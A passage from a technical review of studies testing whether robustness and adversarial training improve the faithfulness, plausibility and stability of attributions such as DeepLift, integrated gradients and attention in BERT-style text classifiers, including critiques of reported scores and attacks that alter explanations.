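Li and colleagues retrained the SST classifier without some of the terms. The table gives each score, with the lead over random in brackets.

| Training | DeepLift, sufficiency | DeepLift, comprehensiveness | Integrated gradients, sufficiency | Integrated gradients, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.71 (0.41) | 0.52 (0.30) | 0.49 (0.19) | 0.43 (0.21) |
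| No attention term | 0.64 (0.32) | 0.44 (0.28) | 0.54 (0.22) | 0.39 (0.23) |
| No gradient penalty | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.28 (0.09) | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.40 (0.21) |
| No virtual adversarial training | 0.31 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.06) | 0.24 (0.10) |
| Neither robustness term | 0.42 (0.04) | 0.17 (0.05) | 0.42 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.08) |

Robustness training accounts for most of the gain. Removing both robustness terms cut DeepLift's comprehensiveness from 0.52 to 0.17, while removing the attention term cut it only to 0.44. With the attention term alone, DeepLift and integrated gradients beat random by about as much as they did in an ordinary classifier.

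Li and colleagues were puzzled that DeepLift's sufficiency was lower with one robustness term (0.31 or 0.32) than with neither (0.42), a result that appears only in the paper's appendix. They suggested that the two terms might interact, that the scores might vary by chance, or that deleting words might produce text too unlike the training data. But the random baseline's sufficiency also fell, from 0.38 with neither term to 0.27 with only the gradient penalty and 0.23 with only virtual adversarial training. DeepLift's lead over the random baseline was therefore no smaller with one term than with neither.

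The leads also suggest that the two terms contribute unequally. Integrated gradients kept nearly all of their lead without the gradient penalty and lost most of their improvement without virtual adversarial training. The same was true of scaled attention. DeepLift needed both terms. (Removing the "gradient penalty" may also have removed the penalty on the weights, since the two form a single term in the objective.)

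Virtual adversarial training had a surprisingly large effect here, given its tiny radius. The benefit may have come from consistency under dropout, which REGEX uses at a rate of 10%. It could also be due to chance, because the ablation covers only SST and the paper doesn't report how much these faithfulness scores vary between runs.

Small design choices had effects as large as those of the robustness terms. When Li and colleagues averaged each token's attributions in step 2 instead of taking their length, DeepLift's sufficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.45, but its comprehensiveness hardly changed. They also tried copying other attributions into the attention weights. Across these versions, attention's comprehensiveness ranged from 0.19 to 0.66.

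A more recent study, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training*, got higher scores without any robustness term. It trained RoBERTa to sort bank customers' queries into 77 types. In one version, the classifier's integrated gradients had to match those of a copy trained earlier. Accuracy on altered queries rose from 70.3% to 77.9% and comprehensiveness from 56.7% to 61.8%, while sufficiency (lower is better) fell from 35.9% to 32.8%. Training on attributions may therefore improve robustness, just as training for robustness may improve attributions. However, the study gives no scores for random rankings, so changes in how the classifiers react to missing words could explain its faithfulness results.

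### Agreement between separately trained classifiers

Li and colleagues also tested whether classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights had similar attributions. They trained four, selected the top 25% of tokens by scaled attention from each, and compared the selections using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either.

The average similarity over the six pairs of classifiers was 0.49 with REGEX and 0.36 with ordinary training. Two equal-sized selections with these similarities would share about 66% and 53% of their tokens, respectively. With RoBERTa, the averages were 0.54 and 0.40. A check comparing the trained BERT classifiers with one whose final layers were untrained gave an average similarity of about 0.20 with either kind of training, not far above the roughly 0.14 expected from two random selections.

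REGEX made attributions more consistent between classifiers, but this isn't direct evidence of faithfulness. Two classifiers can predict the same label from different words, and faithful attributions would then differ. The higher agreement could mean that REGEX classifiers rely on more similar words, or that the attributions contain less noise.

### Classifying from the highlighted words alone

A select-then-predict model extracts the top-ranked words, then classifies the text from those words alone. Li and colleagues used a version called FRESH, which trains a new classifier on the extracts instead of using one that was never trained on shortened texts. For IMDB, the extracts were only 2% of each review, or about five words.

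With DeepLift extracts, REGEX improved the new classifier's F1 score on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. The score rose from 84.4 to 87.3 on SST and from 93.6 to 97.1 on Yelp. With attention extracts, it fell on four of the six datasets. The published REGEX results for gradient times input and integrated gradients are identical in all 18 combinations, including the standard deviations, even though the two methods' faithfulness scores differ. One set of results is probably a copying error.

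FRESH tests whether the extracts help a new classifier find the label, not whether the original classifier used those words. On Yelp, REGEX raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.14 to 0.39, but the score of the classifier trained on attention extracts fell from 90.4 to 87.1. Chrysostomou and Aletras had already found no clear link between faithfulness scores and FRESH performance. Only four of their correlations across the five attribution methods were statistically significant, although five methods are too few to detect such correlations reliably.

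### Were the classifiers more robust?

The REGEX study reports accuracy under attack only in an appendix, for 400 IMDB reviews. The attack changed names of people and places, and contracted or expanded phrases such as "is not".

| | Ordinary BERT | REGEX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack (%) | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 12 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 11.7 | 3.2 |

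REGEX reduced the attack's success rate by nearly three-quarters. But this attack is much weaker than synonym swapping, after which ordinary BERT labels far fewer IMDB reviews correctly. Li and colleagues reported no synonym-swapping attack and didn't attack the classifiers from the ablation, so we can't tell whether the terms that improved the attributions also made the classifier harder to fool.

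## Do other experiments on text agree?

Other experiments on text agree only in part. Robustness training sometimes raises deletion scores and sometimes brings attributions closer to the evidence that people mark. Most of the gains are small, and they vary with the dataset, the attribution method and the type of training. None of the teams rescaled its deletion scores by the range each classifier could reach, so differences in how classifiers react to missing words may affect all of those scores.

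### Deletion scores after training on attacked text

Yoo and Qi used LIME to explain the classifiers they trained on word substitutions with A2T. They took 1,000 test reviews from each dataset and fitted LIME to 1,000 altered copies of each. They then deleted up to ten of the top-ranked words and averaged the fall in the classifier's confidence. The table shows this average, called the AOPC score, in percentage points, where higher is better.

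| Classifier and training | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 7.78 | 12.78 | 33.43 |
| BERT, A2T | 10.74 | 13.18 | 34.25 |
| BERT, A2T with replacement words proposed by BERT | 9.12 | 11.14 | 32.17 |
| BERT, extra texts reworded at random | 7.21 | 10.94 | 32.21 |
| BERT, extra texts translated into German and back | 6.02 | 11.10 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.35 | −1.09 | 0.01 |
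| RoBERTa, A2T | 0.43 | −1.01 | 0.45 |

A2T raised BERT's score by 38% on IMDB but by only 2% on Rotten Tomatoes and 3% on Yelp. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times but did not report how much these scores varied between runs, so the two small gains could be due to chance. They also did not report a score for deleting random words.

Greater robustness didn't always bring a higher AOPC score. Adversarial training with replacement words proposed by BERT cut the success rate of that same attack on Yelp from 47.1% to 27.9%, but AOPC also fell, from 12.78 to 11.14.

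The RoBERTa scores are hard to believe. Taken literally, they mean that deleting LIME's top ten words left RoBERTa's confidence almost unchanged, even in short reviews where ten words can be half the text. But TextFooler fooled ordinary RoBERTa on 94.4% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews it attacked by swapping words. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues disagree and attribute the gap to how each model reacts to masked text. In their own test on film reviews, which used a different attribution method and score, RoBERTa scored only slightly below BERT.

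One of the BERT scores collapsed in the same way, falling from 33.43 to 0.39 on Rotten Tomatoes when the extra training texts had been translated through German. The two classifiers were about equally accurate (85.40% and 85.65%). An error in the scoring code may have caused this, but either way, a measurement that can differ this much between two similar classifiers is weak support for a gain of 0.4 points on Yelp.

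Crothers and colleagues ran a larger test of adversarial training. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four datasets with four methods: TextFooler, DeepWordBug, a genetic search for word swaps, and HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its edits. For each combination, they trained a new classifier on equal amounts of original and attacked text, for a total of 32. The table shows fidelity on unaltered text. Fidelity is higher when fewer of the top-ranked tokens have to be masked to change the label.

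| Dataset and model | Before | After training on DeepWordBug | After TextFooler | After genetic search | After HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 49.1 | 49.9 | 45.4 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 47.7 |
| Climate tweets, BERT | 67.8 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| Climate tweets, RoBERTa | 72.2 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| Wikipedia comments, BERT | 30.4 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 62.4 |
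| Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa | 11.8 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 61.3 |
| Civil Comments, BERT | 10.3 | 80.5 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 32.1 |
| Civil Comments, RoBERTa | 5.0 | 84.6 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity, but the results differ by dataset. On film reviews and tweets, seven fidelity scores rose and nine fell, all by four points or less. On the two sets of comments used for detecting toxic language, all sixteen scores rose, some by very large amounts.

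The jumps more likely come from a difference in how the classifiers label a nearly blank comment than from better attributions, as with the earlier gap between BERT and RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments. The RoBERTa classifier trained against HotFlip fits this explanation. It scored 86.9% on unaltered Civil Comments and 1.0% on attacked ones, which would make sense if most of the attacked comments already had the label it gives to blank text.

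A successful defence can also lower the fidelity score. Before adversarial training, fidelity was usually higher on attacked texts than on unaltered ones, because masking the attacker's few words restored the original label. On film reviews, adversarial training reduced fidelity on attacked texts in all eight cases, for example from 87.9% to 77.5% for BERT and TextFooler. The training had presumably reduced the influence of the attacker's words, as intended.

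### Agreement with evidence that people marked

The most careful experiment relies mainly on human annotations rather than deletion scores. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns diagnosis and procedure codes. Several of them also wrote *Normalized AOPC*. They call the conclusions of the A2T and REGEX studies questionable because both studies compared AOPC scores across models.

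Their classifier has 131 million parameters. It combines a RoBERTa model pre-trained on medical text with an attention layer that computes separate weights for each code. Annotators had marked the words that justify each code in 302 summaries, 61 of which served as the test set. The team trained the classifier in five ways, with ten random seeds for each:

- **Ordinary training** uses only the correct codes.
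- **The gradient penalty** adds the length of the loss gradient, unsquared, multiplied by 0.00001.
- **Projected gradient descent (PGD)** adds the loss at a harmful shift of the embeddings, with each coordinate limited to 0.00001.
- **Token masking** searches for the roughly 10% of the input that is enough to preserve the prediction, then trains the classifier to give the same output from that part alone.
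- **Supervised training** pulls the attention weights towards the marked evidence.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of highlighted tokens that annotators had marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that the attribution highlighted). The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds, in percent. AttInGrad, the team's attribution method, multiplies a token's attention weight by the length of its gradient-times-input vector.

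| Attribution | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | PGD | Token masking | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 33.0 ± 0.7 | 31.4 ± 1.4 | 33.1 ± 1.4 | 32.0 ± 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 33.1 ± 1.3 | 31.4 ± 4.2 | 33.4 ± 2.8 | 32.2 ± 1.7 |
| DeepLift | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 32.2 ± 0.6 | 30.9 ± 1.5 | 32.2 ± 1.4 | 31.3 ± 1.2 |
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 37.7 ± 5.9 | 35.4 ± 8.3 | 37.0 ± 5.5 | 42.2 ± 3.7 |
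| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 41.2 ± 4.0 | 39.3 ± 7.1 | 41.9 ± 3.4 | 43.0 ± 1.9 |

The gradient penalty raised the F1 of gradient times input by 1.4 points, about as much as the score varies between ordinary runs. But the scores are averages over ten runs, which are more precise than single runs. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, the gain is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The gain for integrated gradients is only about one standard error, and the gain for attention is less than half of one. The gradient penalty did not improve AttInGrad, the best of the attribution methods. PGD did slightly worse than ordinary training in every row.

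Edin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 242 summaries, using classifiers trained on the full collection of 47,719. The gradient penalty again improved gradient times input (from 32.0 to 33.2). This time it also improved attention (from 36.4 to 38.5) and perhaps AttInGrad (from 41.5 to 42.2). They attribute the better attention result to luck, since none of the ten penalised runs was unusually bad.

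Attention did badly in some runs because it ranked many tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation, among its top five. These tokens made up 32.2% of the test summaries but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. The more of them attention ranked in its top five, the lower its F1 and comprehensiveness. The team suspects that the network stores information about the surrounding words at these positions, and that the positions vary between runs because the training loss doesn't determine them. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2, over three times the gain from the gradient penalty.

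All of these figures measure plausibility, and the annotations are incomplete. If a summary mentions hypertension several times, the annotator may have marked only the first mention, so an attribution that highlights a later one loses points even if the classifier used it. Supervised training raised attention's plausibility F1 by 5.6 points but made attention less faithful, worsening its sufficiency from 0.29 to 0.42 (lower is better). It hardly changed the F1 of the gradient-based methods, so the team thinks it repaired the attention weights without much changing the classifier's reasoning.

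Some of the study's deletion scores do favour the gradient penalty. Sufficiency improved from 0.17 to 0.14 for gradient times input, from 0.19 to 0.14 for integrated gradients and from 0.29 to 0.23 for attention. For a random ranking it worsened from 0.92 to 0.95, so the improvements did not arise simply because the penalised classifiers coped better with missing text. Comprehensiveness rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 for the same three explanation methods. PGD left sufficiency almost unchanged. These scores modestly support the REGEX result, though raw scores from different classifiers may not be comparable.

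Edin and colleagues say they don't know why plausibility improved. They had expected robust training to make the classifier rely on fewer irrelevant words, which should concentrate the attribution scores on fewer tokens. But the entropy of the gradient-times-input scores, which measures how spread out they are, was 0.74 with or without the gradient penalty. They call this check inconclusive because other changes in the scores could have raised the entropy at the same time. Finding out which words the classifier used would take a perfect attribution method, which is what they were trying to develop. They also speculate that methods designed for images work less well on text.

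More basically, they never attacked the classifiers to test their robustness. The penalty weight and the PGD radius were both tiny, so the training may not have made the classifiers noticeably more robust. If it didn't, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of robustness, although it still shows what the training terms do at those settings.

Li, Hu and colleagues, some of whom later developed REGEX, report larger gains in agreement with human evidence in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2022). Their method, AT-BMC, trains BERT to label a text and mark the passages a person would give as evidence. One term in the objective helps the model match the start of each passage with its end. For robustness, the method changes names, places, numbers and contractions outside the marked evidence, shifts the embeddings as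 FreeLB does, and adds a smoothing penalty with a radius of 0.00001.

The next table shows how well the extracted evidence matched the evidence people marked in film reviews and in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. The figures are F1 scores in percent, with the spread over three runs.

| Training | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full AT-BMC | 50.6 ± 0.54 | 57.3 ± 0.34 |
| Without altered texts | 48.0 ± 0.34 | 55.5 ± 0.48 |
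| Without embedding shifts | 48.1 ± 0.43 | 55.5 ± 0.51 |
| Without either | 47.7 ± 0.59 | 54.7 ± 0.53 |
| Without the start-and-end term | 47.4 ± 0.45 | 55.7 ± 0.43 |

Robustness training added 2.9 points on film reviews and 2.6 on MultiRC, both several times the spread between runs. On film reviews, neither part of the training had much effect without the other. The start-and-end term, which is unrelated to robustness, made about as much difference on film reviews as all the robustness training.

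However, the extracted passages come from a separate output trained on human marks, so they are not attributions. This output can find the right passage even if the classifier ignored those words. This happens in the paper's opening example, where a small edit to a film review flips a BERT classifier's prediction from positive to negative but leaves the extracted evidence unchanged. Better F1 therefore means that the model predicts human marks more accurately, not that the passages are faithful to how the classifier made its prediction.

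Li and colleagues tested robustness by attacking 100 film reviews. Accuracy under TextFooler was 22% for AT-BMC and 1% for ordinary BERT, and under PWWS it was 38% and 3%. But the published success rates imply that AT-BMC labelled only 52 of the 100 reviews correctly before the attacks, compared with 90 for ordinary BERT. That is hard to reconcile with AT-BMC's reported test accuracy of 94.0%. AT-BMC still had more correct answers left after each attack, but the low success rates of attacks against it should be treated with caution.

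### Training the attention weights or the attributions

Some methods apply adversarial training or attribution targets to the explanation itself. In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) trained a recurrent classifier with a single attention layer and shifted its attention scores instead of its embeddings. At each training step, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores before the softmax, moved the scores a fixed distance along the gradient, and added the loss at the new scores to the ordinary loss. A second version builds the shift from the differences between the words' attention scores, which tends to sharpen the contrast between words.

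They measured interpretability as the correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based importance score for each word. These are the results for text classification:

| Training | SST | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.652 | 0.788 | 0.891 | 0.822 |
| Adversarial shifts of the embeddings | 0.647 | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.813 |
| Random shifts of the attention scores | 0.531 | 0.628 | 0.883 | 0.792 |
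| Adversarial shifts of the attention scores | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.868 | 0.835 |
| Adversarial shifts built from score differences | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.897 | 0.891 |

The last method had the highest correlation on all four datasets, and on the question-answering and inference tasks that Kitada and Iyatomi tried. Of these methods, ordinary embedding-space adversarial training is the closest to those that REGEX combines. It raised the correlation on IMDB but changed it by less than 0.01 on the other three datasets.

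Two attributions can correlate highly and both could still be wrong. Part of the agreement may also come from the architecture. In this network, much of the gradient reaches each word through that word's attention weight, so a classifier that puts nearly all its attention on two or three words will tend to have large gradients there too. Kitada and Iyatomi did observe that adversarial training of attention focused it strongly on a few words. They did not test faithfulness by deleting words, did not run word-substitution attacks, and left transformers such as BERT to future work.

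*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* replaces the adversarial search with attribution targets. Besides the version that copies a classifier's own integrated gradients, it takes targets from a larger language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. This model receives the customer's message, instructions and a list of possible labels. The method deletes random sets of words, records the probability of the correct label each time, and fits a linear model to get a score for each word. The label list is meant to highlight words that separate similar requests, such as "check", which distinguishes a question about an alarm from a request to set one. The full method combines these scores with LIME and integrated gradients, then trains RoBERTa so that its own integrated gradients match the result.

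On the bank customers' queries, the full method raised accuracy on altered text from 70.3% to 85.0% and comprehensiveness from 56.7% to 68.2%. It lowered sufficiency, where lower is better, from 35.9% to 24.0%. With five training examples per label, accuracy on altered text rose by 3.0 to 8.3 points on three datasets, and both faithfulness scores improved on all three.

The test texts favour the method, because GPT-4o made them using keyword lists that the method had produced. It added keywords from a similar label to each message or replaced the original keywords with them. Replacement can also change the correct answer, since a customer who asks to "check" an alarm isn't asking to set one. Accuracy and faithfulness didn't always improve together. Adding LIME and integrated gradients to the Llama targets raised accuracy on altered text by another 6.8 points but changed the faithfulness scores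 by 0.3 points or less. The study doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives more reason to separate these outcomes. It tested several ways of using explanations to guide training, and chose the strength of each by how robust the resulting models were. Objectives that constrain the attribution produced the largest gains in plausibility, but a different objective produced most of the largest gains in robustness. Fidelity improved in some settings but less reliably than plausibility. For images, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that adversarially trained models usually had higher AOPC scores than ordinary ones.

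*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) extends the work on text by using SST-2, AG News and IMDB to compare BERT-style classifiers with language models orders of magnitude larger. It measures stability by how often the top-ranked token changes, and warns that an explanation can be "stable yet stably misleading".

### The experiments side by side

| Study | Training | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
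|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Qi | Word substitutions (A2T) | AOPC of LIME | BERT: 7.78 to 10.74 on IMDB, 12.78 to 13.18 on Yelp | Implausible scores near zero for RoBERTa and one BERT classifier |
| Crothers and colleagues | Original and attacked texts in equal parts | Fidelity of integrated gradients | Little change on reviews and tweets, large rises on toxic-comment data | The score depends on how a classifier labels blank text |
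| Edin and colleagues | Gradient penalty, PGD or token masking | Overlap with marked evidence | Gradient times input: 31.6 to 33.0 with the gradient penalty, 31.4 with PGD | Measures plausibility, and nobody attacked the classifiers |
| Li and colleagues | Altered texts and embedding shifts (AT-BMC) | Overlap of extracted passages with human marks | 47.7 to 50.6 on film reviews | The passages come from a separate output trained on human marks |
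| Kitada and Iyatomi | Adversarial shifts of attention scores | Correlation of attention with gradients | 0.652 to 0.876 on SST | Agreement between attributions is not faithfulness |
| *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* | Attribution targets | Comprehensiveness and accuracy on altered text | 56.7% to 68.2% and 70.3% to 85.0% on bank queries | The method's own keyword lists shaped the altered texts |

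## Are the explanations of robust classifiers harder to manipulate?

Training a classifier to resist attacks on its predictions often makes its explanations harder to manipulate too, but in the few tests on text the gains range from large to none. An attack on an explanation changes a few words to shift the attribution while keeping the predicted label the same, so someone who checks only the labels won't notice it.

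### How to attack an explanation

If $A(s)$ is the attribution for a text $s$, the attacker looks for an altered text $\tilde{s}$ that maximises the distance $d(A(\tilde{s}), A(s))$. Both texts must get the same label, and the edits must stay within linguistic limits like those for ordinary word-substitution attacks. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, search for such a text in three steps:

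1. Set each word's embedding to zero in turn and measure how far the attribution moves.
2. Start with the word that moved it most, and try up to 15 counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech.
3. Keep the replacement that moves the attribution furthest without changing the label, then go on to the next word until the limit on replacements is reached.

In tests on six kinds of network and five datasets, including AG News, IMDB and Yelp, the attack lowered the correlation between the old and new attributions much more than swapping in random synonyms did. In a news story about an air base, it changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", "location" to "places" and "Romania" to "Rumania". The correlation for integrated gradients fell to −0.07, while the probability of the correct label fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. Attention weights in transformers seemed more robust to the attack.

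An attacker doesn't need access to the classifier. Ivankay and colleagues collected the most common replacements from half of each test set, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "decent" for "good", and applied them to the other half without running the classifier. These replacements still lowered the correlations.

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a similar attack on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), RoBERTa and a BERT model adversarially trained on TextFooler's output. The table shows the average rank correlation between integrated gradients before and after the attack changed up to 10% of the words. The figures in brackets are for random replacements.

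| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Adversarially trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.64 (0.81) | 0.53 (0.73) |
| AG News | 0.81 (0.86) | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.38 (0.63) |
| IMDB | 0.69 (0.71) | 0.75 (0.80) | 0.45 (0.55) |

The adversarially trained model had the least stable integrated gradients on all three datasets, but with LIME on AG News, its correlation was the highest of the three models, at 0.70. Sinha and colleagues didn't attack an ordinary BERT model, so these results can't show whether adversarial training helped or harmed. The LIME results also include some noise, because LIME's random deletions can give different scores for the same text.

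Neither study's measure takes account of how much the text changed. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide the change in the attribution by the change in the text:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d(A(\tilde{s}), A(s))}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

The attribution distance $d$ is half of one minus the correlation, and $d_s$ measures how much the text's meaning has changed or its fluency has dropped. A high $k$ means a fragile explanation. When the older attack changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key", the correlation fell to 0.6 and $k$ was 1.1. When a new attack, which takes its replacements from a language model as BAE does, changed the phrase to "hit the delete key", the correlation fell to −0.05 and $k$ was 30.

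Across a range of edit limits, the new attack typically raised the estimate of $k$ by 30% to 50% when $d_s$ measured meaning, and by 50% to 150% when it measured fluency. But fluent replacements can change the facts in a text, in which case a change in the attribution may be justified. In a football story, for example, "ben vs. the streak" became "ben vs. the steelers", the team Ben plays for.

### Why smoothing should steady the gradient

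If the second derivatives of the output never exceed $C$ in size, a shift $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most $C\|\delta\|$. Training that lowers curvature should therefore steady gradient-based attributions, just as it should make linear explanations more accurate. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* works this out for a one-layer classifier $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$:

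$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \, \|w\|^2 \, \|x' - x\|$$

This model is too simple to describe most attacks on explanations. Its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. If the activation function $H$ is strictly increasing, changing the input changes only the gradient's length, so a heat map rescaled for display would look the same before and after the attack. In a deeper network, changing the input can also change the gradient's direction, and therefore the relative scores of the words.

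How far the gradient turns when the input shifts slightly depends on the curvature relative to the slope. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) and a small shift in the input adds (0, 0.1) to it. The gradient then turns by about 6 degrees. If an input-gradient penalty had shortened the gradient to (0.1, 0) without reducing the curvature, the same shift would turn it by 45 degrees. The penalty therefore makes the gradient's direction more stable only if it reduces the curvature by a larger factor than the slope.

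Gradient times input and integrated gradients also depend directly on the embeddings, so changing "film" to "movie" can change that word's score even in a linear classifier, which has no curvature. The other words keep their scores. Low curvature near the original embeddings also does not guarantee that the attribution stays stable after a larger change, such as a word swap.

### Two defences on biomedical text

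Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, tested two defences on patients' drug reviews, abstracts of cancer research and hospital discharge summaries. One was A2T, with replacement words from language models suited to each dataset. The other, called FAR, trains on an altered text $\tilde{s}$ with the objective

$$(1 - \beta)\, L(\tilde{s}) + \beta\, d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, $A$ is integrated gradients and $\beta$ sets the weight on keeping the attribution steady. It was 0.85 for the abstracts and 0.7 for the drug reviews.

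They then attacked the explanations, changing up to 5% of the words, or 0.5% in the much longer discharge summaries. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the attack, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

| Dataset | Attribution | Ordinary | A2T | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Gradient | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cancer abstracts | DeepLift | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
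| Cancer abstracts | Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cancer abstracts | Attention | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews | Gradient | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Drug reviews | DeepLift | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Drug reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews | Attention | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Discharge summaries | Gradient | 0.35 | 0.44 | – |
| Discharge summaries | DeepLift | 0.08 | 0.12 | – |
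| Discharge summaries | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Discharge summaries | Attention | 0.70 | 0.76 | – |

A2T raised the similarity in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but most of the gains were small. For integrated gradients, it clearly helped only on the cancer abstracts. FAR did better in all eight of its comparisons. It also made DeepLift and attention more stable, although it hadn't trained on them, so it probably changed the classifier's behaviour in a way that wasn't specific to integrated gradients.

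FAR had an advantage in this test because the researchers used the same search to make its training texts and to attack it. A2T didn't have this advantage, since it trains on attacks against predictions. Training length may also have affected the results, since the ordinary classifiers trained for 50 passes through the data and the defended ones for 20 or 30. Some of the attacks changed medical facts, such as one that replaced "blood sugar control" with "blood pressure control" in a drug review.

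Ivankay and colleagues also cite the experiment by Sinha and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training makes attributions in text more stable, but the experiment's results don't show this. Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is the only aspect of faithfulness they tested.

### Image experiments from 2026

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in the gradient's direction that a small shift of the image could cause. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and lower values mean a steadier gradient.

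| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Vision transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation functions, substituted after training | 10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The penalty was the squared gradient of the correct label's log-probability, the same penalty used in double backpropagation. It reduced sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.11 in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which is roughly equivalent to the gradient turning by 6 degrees instead of 36. It reduced sensitivity much less in the vision transformer.

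A large learning rate worked about as well without any penalty. When training takes large steps, it can't settle in a narrow valley of the loss, so it tends to end where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. In the first layer, this flatness has a direct connection to the input. If $W$ is the weight matrix, then

$$W(x + \delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)x$$

so shifting the input has the same effect as a particular change to the weights. A classifier that tolerates small changes to its weights should therefore tolerate some small changes to its input as well. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this link for deep networks, assuming that training is close to convergence and that a ratio of activations to weights and slopes doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They trained their networks from scratch, so the result may not carry over to text classifiers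 fine-tuned from a pre-trained model.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* got mixed results from two measures of stability on three image datasets. Adversarial training did better on the first measure, which adds random noise to the images. It did worse on every dataset on the second, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's output. For plain gradients, the second score, where lower is better, rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on pictures of clothing and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

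The second result is hard to interpret because robust training is meant to make the output change less. If it halves the change in the explanation but cuts the change in the output to a third, the ratio of the first to the second rises by half, even though the explanation has become more stable. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training lowered the scores to 11.77 and 2.54, which is still worse than with ordinary training.

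### Should an explanation stay the same or change?

The last row of Mehrpanah and colleagues' table shows why stability isn't enough. The altered ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of almost zero, but its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Similarly, an attribution that gave the first word of every text a score of 1 and every other word 0 would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the classifier.

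In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) argue instead that a faithful explanation should change when the predicted label changes, because a new label means different reasoning. They alter a text until the label changes, then measure how much the attribution has changed, which they call adversarial sensitivity. They treat it as a necessary but not sufficient test of faithfulness. Their attacks swap words, misspell them, or change names and numbers. They keep only altered texts for which the classifier gives the new label a probability of at least 70%.

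But a classifier's label can change without its reasoning changing. Suppose a linear classifier computes a review's "positive" score by adding 1.0 for "wonderful" and 0.5 for "film" and subtracting 0.6 for "!". The total is 0.9, so it labels the review positive. An attacker replaces "film" with "flick", for which the classifier subtracts 1.4. The total falls to −1.0, so the classifier labels the review negative and gives that label a probability of 73%. It still treats "wonderful" and "!" as before, so a faithful attribution for "positive" would differ only in the score of the replaced word.

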